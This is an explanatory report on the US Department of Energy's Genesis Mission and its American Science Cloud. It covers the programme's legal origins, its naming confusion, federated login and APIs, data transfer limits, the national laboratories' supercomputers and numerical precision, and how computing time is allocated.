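# The American Science Cloud and the Department of Energy Data Behind the Genesis Mission

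## The Genesis Mission and the laboratories it draws on

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the programme.

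Genesis draws mostly on supercomputers, particle accelerators and X-ray sources that DOE already had, and on the data from decades of work with them. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) is the DOE project that links these resources across laboratories through shared login and software, for research outside the classified weapons programme. AmSC began before Genesis, which explains much of the confusion over names in official and press accounts.

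### The department, its laboratories and their data

The Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Science is the largest federal supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. According to the department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, the office supports more than 22,000 researchers at over 300 institutions and at DOE's 17 national laboratories.

A national laboratory is a large, permanent research centre that DOE owns or funds. The oldest date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Contractors manage nearly all the laboratories; UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Of the 17 laboratories, ten belong to the Office of Science: Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson. Four report to DOE's energy and clean-up offices: Idaho,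 Savannah River, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory). The other three are the weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

Those three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. They also take part in Genesis, and a DOE fact sheet on the programme's challenges lists the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile under its national security pillar. But much of the weapons laboratories' information is classified and cannot be stored on a system that university researchers log in to.

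DOE also builds and runs user facilities, which are instruments or computing centres that outside researchers can apply to use. The Office of Science has 28, and more than 40,000 researchers use them each year. According to the Association of American Universities, they include particle accelerators, experimental reactors, fusion devices, supercomputers, centres for genomics and nanoscience, and light sources, which make X-rays intense enough to reveal the arrangement of atoms in a material.

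Each laboratory grew up around its own instruments and users. A team that wins time on an X-ray source typically gets an account there, collects data in whatever format the detector produces, and leaves the files on that laboratory's storage or takes a copy home. If the team then needs a supercomputer in another state, it applies again, opens a second account and learns a second set of commands. Dylan McReynolds, who leads work on data platforms at the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley Lab's X-ray facility, gave an example in an interview with Cindy Lee, reprinted on a light-source website as *American Science and Security Cloud*. A scientist from the US Department of Agriculture scans samples in California, analyzes the data on Argonne's computers in Illinois, and then wants the results to reach agricultural researchers generally.

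The Department of Energy's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025) confirms that the department's research network, ESnet, already connects the entire laboratory complex, including every supercomputer centre and user facility. The gaps are in the services that run on this network. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's webinar *Introduction to the American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025), the project's leaders named three problems they were working on: account creation and login, support for AI training and simulation jobs, and the lack of a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program uses to request a service from another.

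The volume of data also makes them hard to move. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes. A network link running at a constant 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) a second takes 80 seconds to send a terabyte, 22 hours to send a petabyte, two and a half years to send an exabyte and about 2,500 years to send a zettabyte. A laboratory can therefore send a petabyte if it has to, but at the exabyte scale copying is impractical for most purposes, and a shared platform has to run the computation near the data or move only the part that a job needs.

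### From a budget law to an executive order

The phrase "American science cloud" entered federal law on 4 July 2025, in section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the budget act known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers a system of government, academic and private programmes and infrastructure that uses cloud computing to support research, data sharing and analysis, in compliance with legal, regulatory and privacy standards. This is loose enough to include almost any shared computing service for scientists.

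Congress gave firmer instructions about data and models. It told the Secretary of Energy to have the national laboratories work with US industry to structure, clean and preprocess DOE's scientific data so that AI models can use them. The Secretary must also begin "seed efforts" for self-improving AI models that run on those data, though the section has no definition of "self-improving". The cloud's only role in the section is to provide these models to the scientific community, as Congress required, to speed up work on new energy technologies. Congress appropriated $150 million for all of this, available until 30 September 2026.

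On 22 August 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited its laboratories to propose a team to build the American Science Cloud. The call, *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025), described the cloud as the software and hardware infrastructure for the department's AI data and model development. The laboratories had until 15 September to respond, and only the ten Office of Science laboratories could apply to lead. The design was to build on the Integrated Research Infrastructure programme, an older DOE effort to connect its facilities that had produced an architecture blueprint in 2023.

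In the invitation, DOE separated "infrastructure partners", who would build the system, from "data providers", who would use it. It told applicants to leave out the data providers because DOE would choose them later. DOE therefore started with the infrastructure, although Congress had put the data first.

A companion call from the Department of Energy, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium*, covered the models. Argonne leads the consortium (ModCon), the laboratories' joint project to build scientific AI models and tools that run on AmSC.

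AmSC started on 1 October 2025 as a 12-month project led by Oak Ridge, with partners at eleven other laboratories. The 12 months ended on the day the funding in the July law expired. Oak Ridge presented the project to its first users on 13 November 2025, and the name Genesis does not appear in the slides.

Eleven days later Trump signed Executive Order 14363, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He compared the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and called the federal government's scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, without giving a figure for their size. The operative part is an instruction to the Secretary of Energy to establish and operate an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform has to provide:

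- supercomputers and secure cloud computing for training and running AI models;
- AI frameworks, including agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own;
- predictive models, simulations and design tools;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks;
- secure access to open, proprietary and federally curated data, and to synthetic data from DOE's computers;
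- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

All of this is subject to rules on classification, export control, privacy and intellectual property, and the Secretary must set up procedures for vetting users.

Trump's order neither created the American Science Cloud (AmSC) nor mentioned it. DOE linked AmSC to Genesis on 10 December, when it announced $320 million in AI awards and called AmSC a cornerstone of the platform's infrastructure, in wording reproduced in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also writes in his notes on the project that AmSC was funded before Genesis took it over as its infrastructure pillar. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the December awards as a whole appeared to mix new initiatives with programmes DOE had already planned, and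 that the order commits no funding. Part of the money for the awards came from the July law.

The order did set dates. Counting from 24 November 2025, they fall as follows.

| Time allowed | Date | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available to the mission, including industry partners' |
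| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify initial data and models; plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and production sites capable of AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president a first annual report on the platform's status and results |

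The 270-day item is the only one that would show a working platform, but it is also the weakest requirement. The Secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, one challenge is enough, and the duty depends on available appropriations.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), published on 12 February, lists challenges that range from planning the power grid to digitising eight decades of nuclear research. NNSA will address the security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism, according to the department's March slide deck, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

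### Names that sources mix up

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The whole programme: platform, challenges, research awards, partnerships and training |
| American Science and Security Platform | The programme's entire technical platform, as the executive order set it up |
| Genesis Mission Platform | The same platform under DOE's shorter name |
| American Science Cloud (AmSC) | The project that links laboratories' computers, data, models and instruments; the platform's open-science layer |
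| ModCon | The Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds models and tools to run on AmSC |
| American Science and Security Cloud | Apparently a blend of two names above; sometimes the whole platform, sometimes AmSC |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | A membership body through which companies, universities and others join the programme |

The Department of Energy (DOE) uses the two platform names interchangeably. Its March slides give one name in brackets after the other, above a diagram that shows AmSC, ModCon and NNSA-funded teams building the platform together. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* has one name in its title and the other in its first sentence.

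The name "American Science and Security Cloud" is more confusing. The *American Science and Security Cloud* article opens with a description that matches, nearly word for word, DOE's description of the whole platform. But a few lines later McReynolds explains that Oak Ridge is coordinating it and that it offers a common model repository and a common data catalogue, which describes AmSC. A reader who took the article literally would conclude that researchers at an X-ray source were already using the full national security platform, when they were trying out its open-science layer.

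DOE's current page on the challenges uses both official names. According to the page, Fermilab physicists are building collider datasets on the American Science Cloud (AmSC), and Los Alamos has adapted its research agent, URSA, for the American Science and Security Platform. Two examples are not enough to show that open laboratories use the cloud and weapons laboratories use the platform. Since AmSC is part of the platform, a given project could be accurately described as using either.

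AmSC supplies the computing, storage, network and catalogues, and ModCon supplies the models, but the division is less clear in practice because both work on data. In the March slides, ModCon has "data detectives", who find out what data exist and where, and a group that writes common standards for AI-ready data, meaning data clean and well described enough to train a model. AmSC's data services then catalogue the datasets and move them between sites.

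In its call for proposals, DOE used "cloud-like" to mean hiding the complexity of the underlying machines from the user. Lockwood, who gives the pronunciation of AmSC as "am-sec", complains that it has virtually nothing to do with commercial cloud providers and that DOE chose to invent its own cloud. The complaint is fair about who runs the core system but overstated about the plan, since Oak Ridge's webinar listed Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google as collaborators and connecting commercial clouds as one team's job. According to the project's website, the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, full deployment is still to come, and the research teams already on the system are using early prototypes.

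The newest source of confusion is that the Department of Energy (DOE) has begun replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)". On 18 September 2026, DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) still described a programme to "harness AI" for breakthroughs in energy, science and security. By December, "Super Intelligence (SI)" had replaced "AI" in that otherwise unchanged sentence, and the platform's "AI systems" had become "SI systems". The new label refers to the same technology and has nothing to do with superintelligence in the usual sense of a machine far beyond human ability. DOE has not applied it consistently. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 8 October, says a project whose title begins "Multi-agent AI Expert" will produce a geothermal "SI platform", and one of the 26 challenges is still called "Discovering Quantum Algorithms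 with AI".

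## How the American Science Cloud connects separate laboratories

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) connects supercomputers, storage and instruments that the laboratories still own and run. Its shared services give users one login, one set of commands, one catalogue of datasets and one way to move files between sites. Such an arrangement is usually called "federated", meaning that separate institutions keep their own systems but accept common logins and interfaces.

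The shared services are fairly centralised. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) leads the project. The ORNL webinar of November 2025 described a single instance of each service, with one point of entry, which passes work to several facilities. According to a second ORNL webinar, by January 2026 the project was running some of the shared software, including a tool for tracking experiments, on Amazon's commercial cloud.

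Requests pass through two interfaces. A researcher, or a researcher's program, sends a request to the AmSC API, which forwards it to the right service. To have a laboratory do something, such as start a job or list a directory, that service uses the IRI API, which each facility installs in front of its own systems. The facility's scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns them to processors, still determines when the job runs.

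### Partners and leadership

An infrastructure partner is a laboratory centre or project that contributes computers, storage or network capacity, a service such as data curation, or data to the platform. The Department of Energy listed 17 initial partners in March 2026. They include the department's three large computing centres, which are the Oak Ridge and Argonne Leadership Computing Facilities (OLCF and ALCF) and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley Lab. Other partners include the research network ESnet and a team that represents accelerators, X-ray sources and neutron sources at seven laboratories. The company General Atomics contributes a "digital twin" (a computer replica) of DIII-D, the fusion experiment it runs in San Diego.

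Before anyone can use a centre's machine through AmSC, the centre must install the IRI API, report whether its systems are up, and make its datasets visible in the catalogue, though it can limit access to particular users. It must also adopt AmSC's login, according to the American Science Cloud's *Federated ID / SSO* page. Other partners mostly use services. An X-ray facility might send its measurements to a computing centre, train a model on them there and report the results to the scientists who took the data. ORNL expected such partners to do this by hand through a web portal at first and to automate it later.

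Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge directs the project. The two deputies are Arjun Shankar of Oak Ridge and Inder Monga of Berkeley Lab, who is also ESnet's executive director. An organisation chart in Department of Energy slides from April 2026 shows the following division of work.

| Division | Led from | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Oak Ridge | Accounts and access, monitoring, help for users |
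| Interfaces and services | Oak Ridge | AmSC API and portals, data catalogue, data movement, links to partners' machines |
| AI services | Argonne | Model catalogues, training software, agents |
| Partner integration | Berkeley Lab | IRI API, commercial clouds, industry and other government partners |

All of these posts are at the laboratories with the large computing centres, which have the most experience with outside users. The other laboratories help lead the teams one level down, most of which have leads from two or three institutions. For instance, Jefferson Lab and Oak Ridge jointly lead the data services team. The American Science Cloud also has a science council with a chair from Fermilab, and an industry council of ten companies.

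### One login for many sites

In July 2026 the laboratories and user facilities still required "dozens of different login systems and interfaces", Monga said in ESnet's *Q&A* (2026). AmSC addresses this with federated identity, in which one institution accepts another's verification of a person's identity. NERSC's *Federated Identity* guide compares it to a master key.

A researcher opens the AmSC portal and picks a home laboratory from a menu. The portal sends the researcher to that laboratory's login page, where the laboratory checks the password. The laboratory's server then sends AmSC a signed confirmation of the researcher's identity, so AmSC never receives the password. This kind of login was already common before the project began. By May 2024, more than 1,400 NERSC users were logging in with a home laboratory's identity (Department of Energy, 2024).

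The single login helps researchers at some institutions more than others. According to the American Science Cloud (AmSC) *Getting Started* guide, staff of Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC can log in directly. Staff of Pacific Northwest, the three weapons laboratories and the department itself can use a department-wide identity called OneID, though some may need to be on their laboratory's network. Everyone else, including university researchers, currently has to apply for an AmSC account with its own password, which adds another login to those they already have.

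Researchers need permission as well as an identity to use AmSC's resources. AmSC manages permissions through virtual organisations, groups whose members belong to different institutions but share permissions. It awards resources to projects, not individuals, so a researcher has to join a project, and its principal investigator or a deputy approves each member.

Programs cannot easily fill in a login page, so they use access tokens. A token is a string of characters that a login service issues after a successful login and that a program attaches to each later request. Tokens expire, which limits the damage if someone steals one, but their lifetimes differ between laboratories. According to the ALCF guide, its tokens last 48 hours and can be renewed automatically for up to seven days before the user must log in again. Tokens for an older NERSC interface last about ten minutes. Software that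 supervises jobs at both sites must handle both rules.

It is less clear whether a single token works at every site. Corley (2026), deputy director of ModCon, reported in May in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* that users still needed an account at each facility, and called a single AmSC token critical for growth. In September, Li, Chunduru and colleagues (2026) reported in *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* that identity was the only capability they examined that AmSC fully provides. But they were assessing whether AmSC can control who joins a shared training project, which is easier than getting every supercomputer to accept the same credential.

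The project's own software for running jobs at several sites fits Corley's account better. The American Science Cloud's *AmSC Resource Orchestration Client Toolkit* checks a file on the user's computer for a separate token for each facility. If it finds no token for a facility, it uses a general AmSC token, and if it has neither, it skips that facility.

### Common commands

The AmSC API accepts requests over the web, as most commercial online services do. Scientists who write in Python can send these requests through the project's Python client, which has commands to browse and register datasets and models, transfer data, and start and monitor workflows. The American Science Cloud's *AmSC Python SDK* page describes several of these interfaces as drafts and limits the client to early users.

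The IRI API does the work at the laboratory's end. The American Science Cloud's *IRI-API* page lists six functions: the status of machines, job management, file management, information about allocations (a project's share of computing time), orchestration of resources, and management of the long-distance network. Argonne's version shows what some of them involve:

- A status request returns the condition of each machine.
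- A job request names the program to run, the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), the time limit, the queue and the project to charge. The user can then check whether the job is queued, held, active, completed, failed or cancelled.
- File requests list directories, read parts of files, change permissions and delete. They can also compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that shows whether a copy matches the original.
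- An account request returns the user's projects and their allocations.

Users still have to account for differences between machines. Even within Argonne, they must name one storage system in a job for the Aurora supercomputer and others in a job for the smaller Polaris. Argonne has also temporarily restricted the file commands to users of two of its machines. A program written for one site should therefore need new settings at another, which is much less work than rewriting it.

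In January the project had a design and placeholder code for jobs and files. By May researchers could submit jobs remotely to all three large computing centres, but file operations were limited, according to a talk for high-energy physicists (Childers, 2026, *Intro to AmSC for HEP*).

### Moving the data

AmSC transfers ordinary files with Globus, a service run by the University of Chicago that research institutions had adopted long before AmSC. The user names a source and a destination, and Globus copies the files, restarts the transfer after a failure and checks the result. Users reach Globus through AmSC's data movement service, which has its own interface and login. The January demonstration used AmSC-issued tokens to move data between NERSC and Oak Ridge.

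The files travel over ESnet, and the speed of the link sets a lower limit on the transfer time. One petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so transferring it at 400 gigabits (4 × 10¹¹ bits) per second takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.

A real transfer will usually take longer, because the slowest part of the path limits its speed. To fill a 400-gigabit link, the storage at one end has to read 50 gigabytes a second and the storage at the other has to write just as fast. If only 10 gigabytes a second is available at either end, the petabyte takes 28 hours, even on a faster network.

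Data split into many small files takes longer to transfer than the same amount of data in large files. A petabyte of one-megabyte images is a billion files. If the software needed a millisecond to open, check and close each file, and handled them one at a time, that overhead alone would take more than 11 days. Transfer tools reduce this delay by handling many files at once, and laboratories can pack small files into large ones beforehand.

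Distance and security also add delays. A signal takes roughly 60 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, so a sender must keep about 3 gigabytes of unacknowledged data in transit to fill a 400-gigabit link. The standard internet protocol treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and slows the transfer. Firewalls at a laboratory's edge can drop packets if they cannot inspect traffic fast enough. Other users share the link, and verifying the copy requires rereading the whole petabyte. The slides of ESnet's *Performant Perimeter Security* state that science needs computing, storage and code as well as a network.

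Some experiments can avoid files altogether by streaming. A detector sends its readings over the network straight into the memory of a distant computer, which starts the analysis while the experiment is still running. *AI (Artificial Intelligence), AmSC (American Science Cloud), and the Genesis Mission* (Guok, 2026) describes a system called EJFAT that spreads such a stream over many processors at 100 gigabits a second or more. ESnet (2026) reported in July that direct streaming cut the processing time for nuclear physics data from hours to minutes at the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in Michigan. ESnet also keeps copies of files at points inside the network. Guok, who is ESnet's chief technology officer and leads AmSC's partner integration, puts data reuse from these caches at 70%.

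The design of ESnet7, the network's next generation, will depend largely on AmSC and Genesis, according to Robinson (2026), though the project still has to go through the department's approval process. Guok expects ESnet7 to provide 50–70% more capacity than the historical growth trend, to make room for AI.

### A training job from request to result

The April slides describe how AmSC should handle a job such as adapting an existing image model to a Berkeley Lab scientist's X-ray images.

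1. The scientist logs in through Berkeley Lab and asks for the training run on a web page, in a Python program or through an AI agent. The virtual organisation service issues a token for the project.
2. The resource orchestration service looks for a free machine that the project may use. If the scientist has not chosen a site, a program called the facility coordinator picks one, as the project explained in the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*.
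3. The data movement service copies the images to the chosen site, so that the data and the model are in the same place.
4. The job loads its AI software from a collection that AmSC intends to keep the same at every site, so that the scientist does not have to rebuild it for each machine.
5. The IRI API submits the job to the site's scheduler, where it waits its turn.
6. While the job runs, a tracking tool such as MLflow records its settings and its accuracy. AmSC's operations service records where and when it ran, so that others can later trace how the scientist produced the model.

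This was still a design in part. The April slides marked computing across all the sites as work in progress.

A demonstration that month covered nearly the whole sequence at one site. At a joint ModCon and AmSC hackathon, a researcher typed a one-line request to train a model on the Polaris supercomputer. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the training program, authenticated itself, moved the files with Globus, submitted the job through Argonne's IRI API, monitored it and returned a report. According to Corley, the process took under two minutes, including 14.3 seconds of training, and the model classified 99.3% of its test images correctly.

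The team used production systems throughout, so the test is good evidence that the login, transfer and job commands work together. It is weak evidence about anything larger, because the images came from MNIST, a beginner's set of handwritten digits small enough for a laptop, and the researcher had named the machine, so the system didn't have to find a free one. A petabyte dataset or a long queue would have tested different parts of the system.

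Keeping track of jobs was harder than starting them. Corley lists job status among the problems the hackathon exposed, because agents could not reliably tell a stalled job from a running one. Li and colleagues found a larger gap in work that spans several sites. Each facility monitors only the jobs on its own machines, and MLflow records each run's results but does not show the overall state of the work. When a multi-site run fails, no one can see the complete sequence of events.

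### Where the connections break

Much of what looked automatic in the spring depended on manual work by staff. AmSC administrators had to add each user's Globus identity to an approved list and set up storage space individually. That is manageable for a few dozen early users, but Corley was planning for more than 100 Genesis teams and wanted both processes automated by October. Transfers between facilities also needed automation.

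According to the April slides presented by the product manager Deborah Bard, many of the obstacles to federated identity concern policy and governance, not technology. Berkeley Lab can confirm a person's identity, but Argonne remains responsible for who runs code on its own machines. Argonne may have its own rules on user agreements, foreign nationals and export-controlled software, and confirming someone's identity does not show that they have met those rules. In March, a group of experts from across the department was still working on a common plan for cybersecurity and user vetting.

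*OpenCosmo* (2026) describes a web portal where researchers can query very large simulations of the universe. The portal has a working login based on Globus, but its developers cannot open it to the public because a query starts a job on a computer at NERSC or Argonne. Users must have an account at one of those two centres or work at a DOE laboratory. The developers hope AmSC's shared identity will help them add sites. A shared identity could save approved users from having to apply twice, but outsiders would remain ineligible until the facilities changed their rules.

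European experience also suggests that setting up the technology is easier than agreeing on access rules. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a research platform with users in several countries, where one login service acts as a trusted broker for outside identity providers. Users' access ranges from a short demonstration to the full resources, depending on their group and the rights their home institution confirms. AmSC has a similar broker, but the laboratories have not agreed on what each level of access should allow.

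### The case for a central data centre

Many of these difficulties would disappear if DOE put its computers and data in one place. A single operator could have one login system, security office, scheduler and set of software, and could design the parts to fit together. Guok points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft now design their networks together with their computing, storage and AI chips. AmSC, by contrast, has to connect machines that different laboratories bought at different times for different purposes.

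The argument is strongest for very large training runs. The processors in such a run exchange results constantly, and Guok cites a Meta figure showing that networking can take up over half the time for some benchmark models. In November 2025 AmSC had no way to split one job across several facilities, so the largest model a team could train in a single job depended on how much of one machine it could get, regardless of the partners' total computing capacity.

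One argument for federation is that exabytes of data would take too long to copy to a central site, and the instruments would keep producing more in the meantime. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* stresses that AI jobs can run where instruments and simulations produce their data. DOE also already owns the machines, and some experiments need a computer nearby to get an answer before their beam time ends. If one laboratory's systems break down, the others keep working, although a failure of the common login could still lock users out of all of them.

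Some data could not go to a central site, however fast the network. Li and colleagues give the examples of protected information, export-controlled measurements and companies' proprietary data. They propose that AmSC offer federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving the data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes into an improved model and returns it to the sites for another round of training.

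Li and colleagues say AmSC already has several of the parts needed for federated learning, but its weak point here is again that each laboratory controls its own machines. Supercomputer schedulers favour a few long jobs, while federated learning needs many short ones that finish at about the same time. If one site's job sits in a queue, the others may have to wait for it, and Li and colleagues expect queues and slow sites to take more time than the computation. They ask for reserved slots or a way to start training automatically at each site whenever a new version of the model arrives.

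## The supercomputers and commercial clouds behind the platform

The largest open-science computers for Genesis work are at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne near Chicago and Berkeley Lab in California. In late 2026, Frontier, Lux, Aurora and Perlmutter were running, and Discovery, Equinox, Solstice and Doudna were planned or due to arrive.

Computer speeds are usually given in flops, the number of additions or multiplications a machine performs each second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ flops, and an exaflop is 10¹⁸ flops, or 1,000 petaflops. All eight machines get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

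| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Size or measured speed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD processors and MI250X GPUs | 1.353 exaflops | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD processors and MI355X GPUs | Over 4,000 GPUs; 0.221 exaflops | Running, newly opened |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD "Venice" processors and MI430X GPUs | Faster than Frontier | Planned for 2028 |
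| Aurora | Argonne | Intel processors and GPUs | 1.012 exaflops | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 10,000 GPUs | Planned; first due in early 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | Planned; no date |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley Lab | AMD processors and Nvidia A100 GPUs | 0.079 exaflops | Running |
| Doudna | Berkeley Lab | Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and GPUs | Over ten times Perlmutter's performance | Due in late 2026 |

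The exaflop figures come from the standard test for the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked Frontier third and Aurora fourth in June. China's LineShine was first, and El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, was second. The top ten did not change in November (TOP500, 2026).

### New machines and late ones

Lux is the first supercomputer that DOE has added for Genesis. In July, AMD expected funded projects to start on it in October. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux and Discovery are covered by a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. ORNL expects delivery of Discovery in 2028, so Frontier will remain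 the laboratory's main machine for simulation until then.

Lux has an advantage for teams that already use Frontier, because both machines can access the same file system, Orion, which holds over 600 petabytes. A team can run a simulation on Frontier, leave the results on Orion and train a model on them with Lux, without sending anything over the long-distance network.

OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre that operates Lux, offers two ways to run work on it. Slurm, the usual scheduler on supercomputers, puts jobs in a queue. Kubernetes, which began in the commercial cloud industry, can keep a service, such as a model that researchers can query, running continuously. OLCF plans to shift nodes between the two as demand changes.

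Argonne's new machines are further behind. In October 2025 the laboratory said that construction for Equinox would start immediately, with delivery in 2026 (ALCF, *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*). DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* gave an expected date of the first half of 2026. But in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages", and ALCF's *Genesis Mission* put them in early development. Solstice would have about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux, so most of the computing in any total that includes it is not yet available to researchers. In the meantime, Argonne's Genesis teams have Aurora and the smaller Polaris.

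NERSC, the computing centre at Berkeley Lab, is preparing to replace its Perlmutter supercomputer with Doudna for its more than 11,000 users. A small early version of Doudna, called Cech, arrived in January 2026. According to Berkeley Lab (2026), NERSC and the manufacturer, Dell, wanted Cech mainly to practise installing the hardware and testing the software, so they did not open it to users at first. After this work, Cech will support Genesis. In March the laboratory still planned to deploy the full Doudna system at the end of the year.

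### Why the advertised speeds differ so much

Makers of AI computers often advertise speeds in the tens or thousands of exaflops, far above Frontier's 1.353. Most of the difference comes from numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each value. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 significant digits. An 8-bit number (FP8) can have at most 256 values, and a 4-bit number (FP4) at most 16.

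Most simulations need the long, 64-bit format. A model of the climate or of a fusion plasma calculates the state of the system from its state a moment earlier, and may repeat this millions of times. The computer rounds the result at every step, and the errors can build up. Rounding can also wipe out small changes. A 32-bit number keeps about seven digits, so adding 1 to 100 million in that format gives 100 million again, while the 64-bit format keeps the 1. If a simulation used 32 bits to add a tiny amount of heat to a large total in this way, the total would never rise.

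Training an AI model tolerates less precise arithmetic. The software repeatedly makes slight adjustments to billions of parameters, using random samples of the data. Each adjustment is already approximate because it depends on which examples were drawn, so a little more rounding usually does no harm. The software must still rescale numbers to fit the short format and keep some running totals at higher precision. Circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller, so a chip can hold many more of them, and its memory can deliver eight 8-bit numbers in place of one 64-bit number.

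OLCF's specifications for Lux show how much the choice of format matters on a single machine.

| Format | Main use | Peak speed of Lux |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Simulation | 317 petaflops |
| FP8 | Training AI models | 20 exaflops |
| FP4 | Running trained models | 40 exaflops |

Lux is thus 63 times as fast at FP8 as at FP64, and 126 times as fast at FP4. Frontier is six times as fast as Lux on the same 64-bit test, even though Lux's 40 exaflops is about 30 times Frontier's 1.353. Cech has only 144 GPUs, but its 1.44 exaflops at FP4 is higher than Frontier's score. At FP64, Cech's peak is 5.76 petaflops, less than half a percent of what Frontier achieved.

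Part of the gap also comes from the difference between peak and measured speed. Peak speed assumes that every chip works at its maximum rate all the time. Lux measured 220.79 petaflops on the standard TOP500 test, or 70% of its FP64 peak. Even that test produces higher speeds than many real simulations, because it solves a dense set of equations that keeps the processors busy, while many simulations spend more of their time waiting for data from memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) reports results on a test closer to such work, where Frontier reached 14.05 petaflops, about 1% of its score on the standard test, and Aurora reached 5.6. Frontier was about a third faster than Aurora on the standard test but two and a half times as fast on this one.

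Simulations can sometimes use low-precision numbers too. HPE (2025), which built Frontier, reports that the machine reached 11.4 exaflops on a test that does most of the arithmetic at low precision and then corrects the answer. That is more than eight times Frontier's FP64 score. Scientists whose equations allow this could get much more performance from the new AI hardware, but they would have to adapt their programs first.

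Even two "AI" speeds may not be comparable. Nvidia's figure of 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice comes to 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs. Berkeley Lab's FP4 figure for Cech, which also uses Blackwell GPUs, comes to 10 petaflops per GPU. The likely reason is that Nvidia often quotes speeds for models in which half the parameters are zero, which the chip can skip. For planning a project, the number of GPUs and the numerical format the project needs are more useful than the announced exaflops.

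### Who gets time on the machines

An AmSC login identifies a researcher but does not include computing hours, which a computing centre must grant separately to the researcher's project. Centres usually measure these in node-hours, each being the use of one node for one hour, and deduct them from the project's balance as its jobs run. In ORNL's January demonstration, the AmSC login opened a user portal and a staff hub. Projects and allocations were in a separate prototype for principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects.

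DOE's centres were allocating computer time long before AmSC. Oak Ridge and Argonne have traditionally awarded most of the time on their largest machines through INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers anywhere. Reviewers judge the science and whether it needs a computer of that size. The department has awarded another share to work that fits its own priorities, and the centres' directors have kept some for short projects and tests. At NERSC, DOE's programme managers distribute most of the time, mainly to research that the Office of Science funds. Researchers in these programmes don't pay for their hours if they intend to publish the results.

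OLCF expects Lux to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs in each node. It dedicates half of those hours to Genesis and reserves the other half for users who pay DOE's rate for user facilities. AMD, which invested in Lux alongside DOE, will use some of the paid half for its own development and testing and offer some to public or private partners.

A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for a six-month period, which OLCF says is enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. The paid half amounts to 875,000 node-hours every six months, so at most five partners could buy the minimum at once, and fewer once AMD has taken its share.

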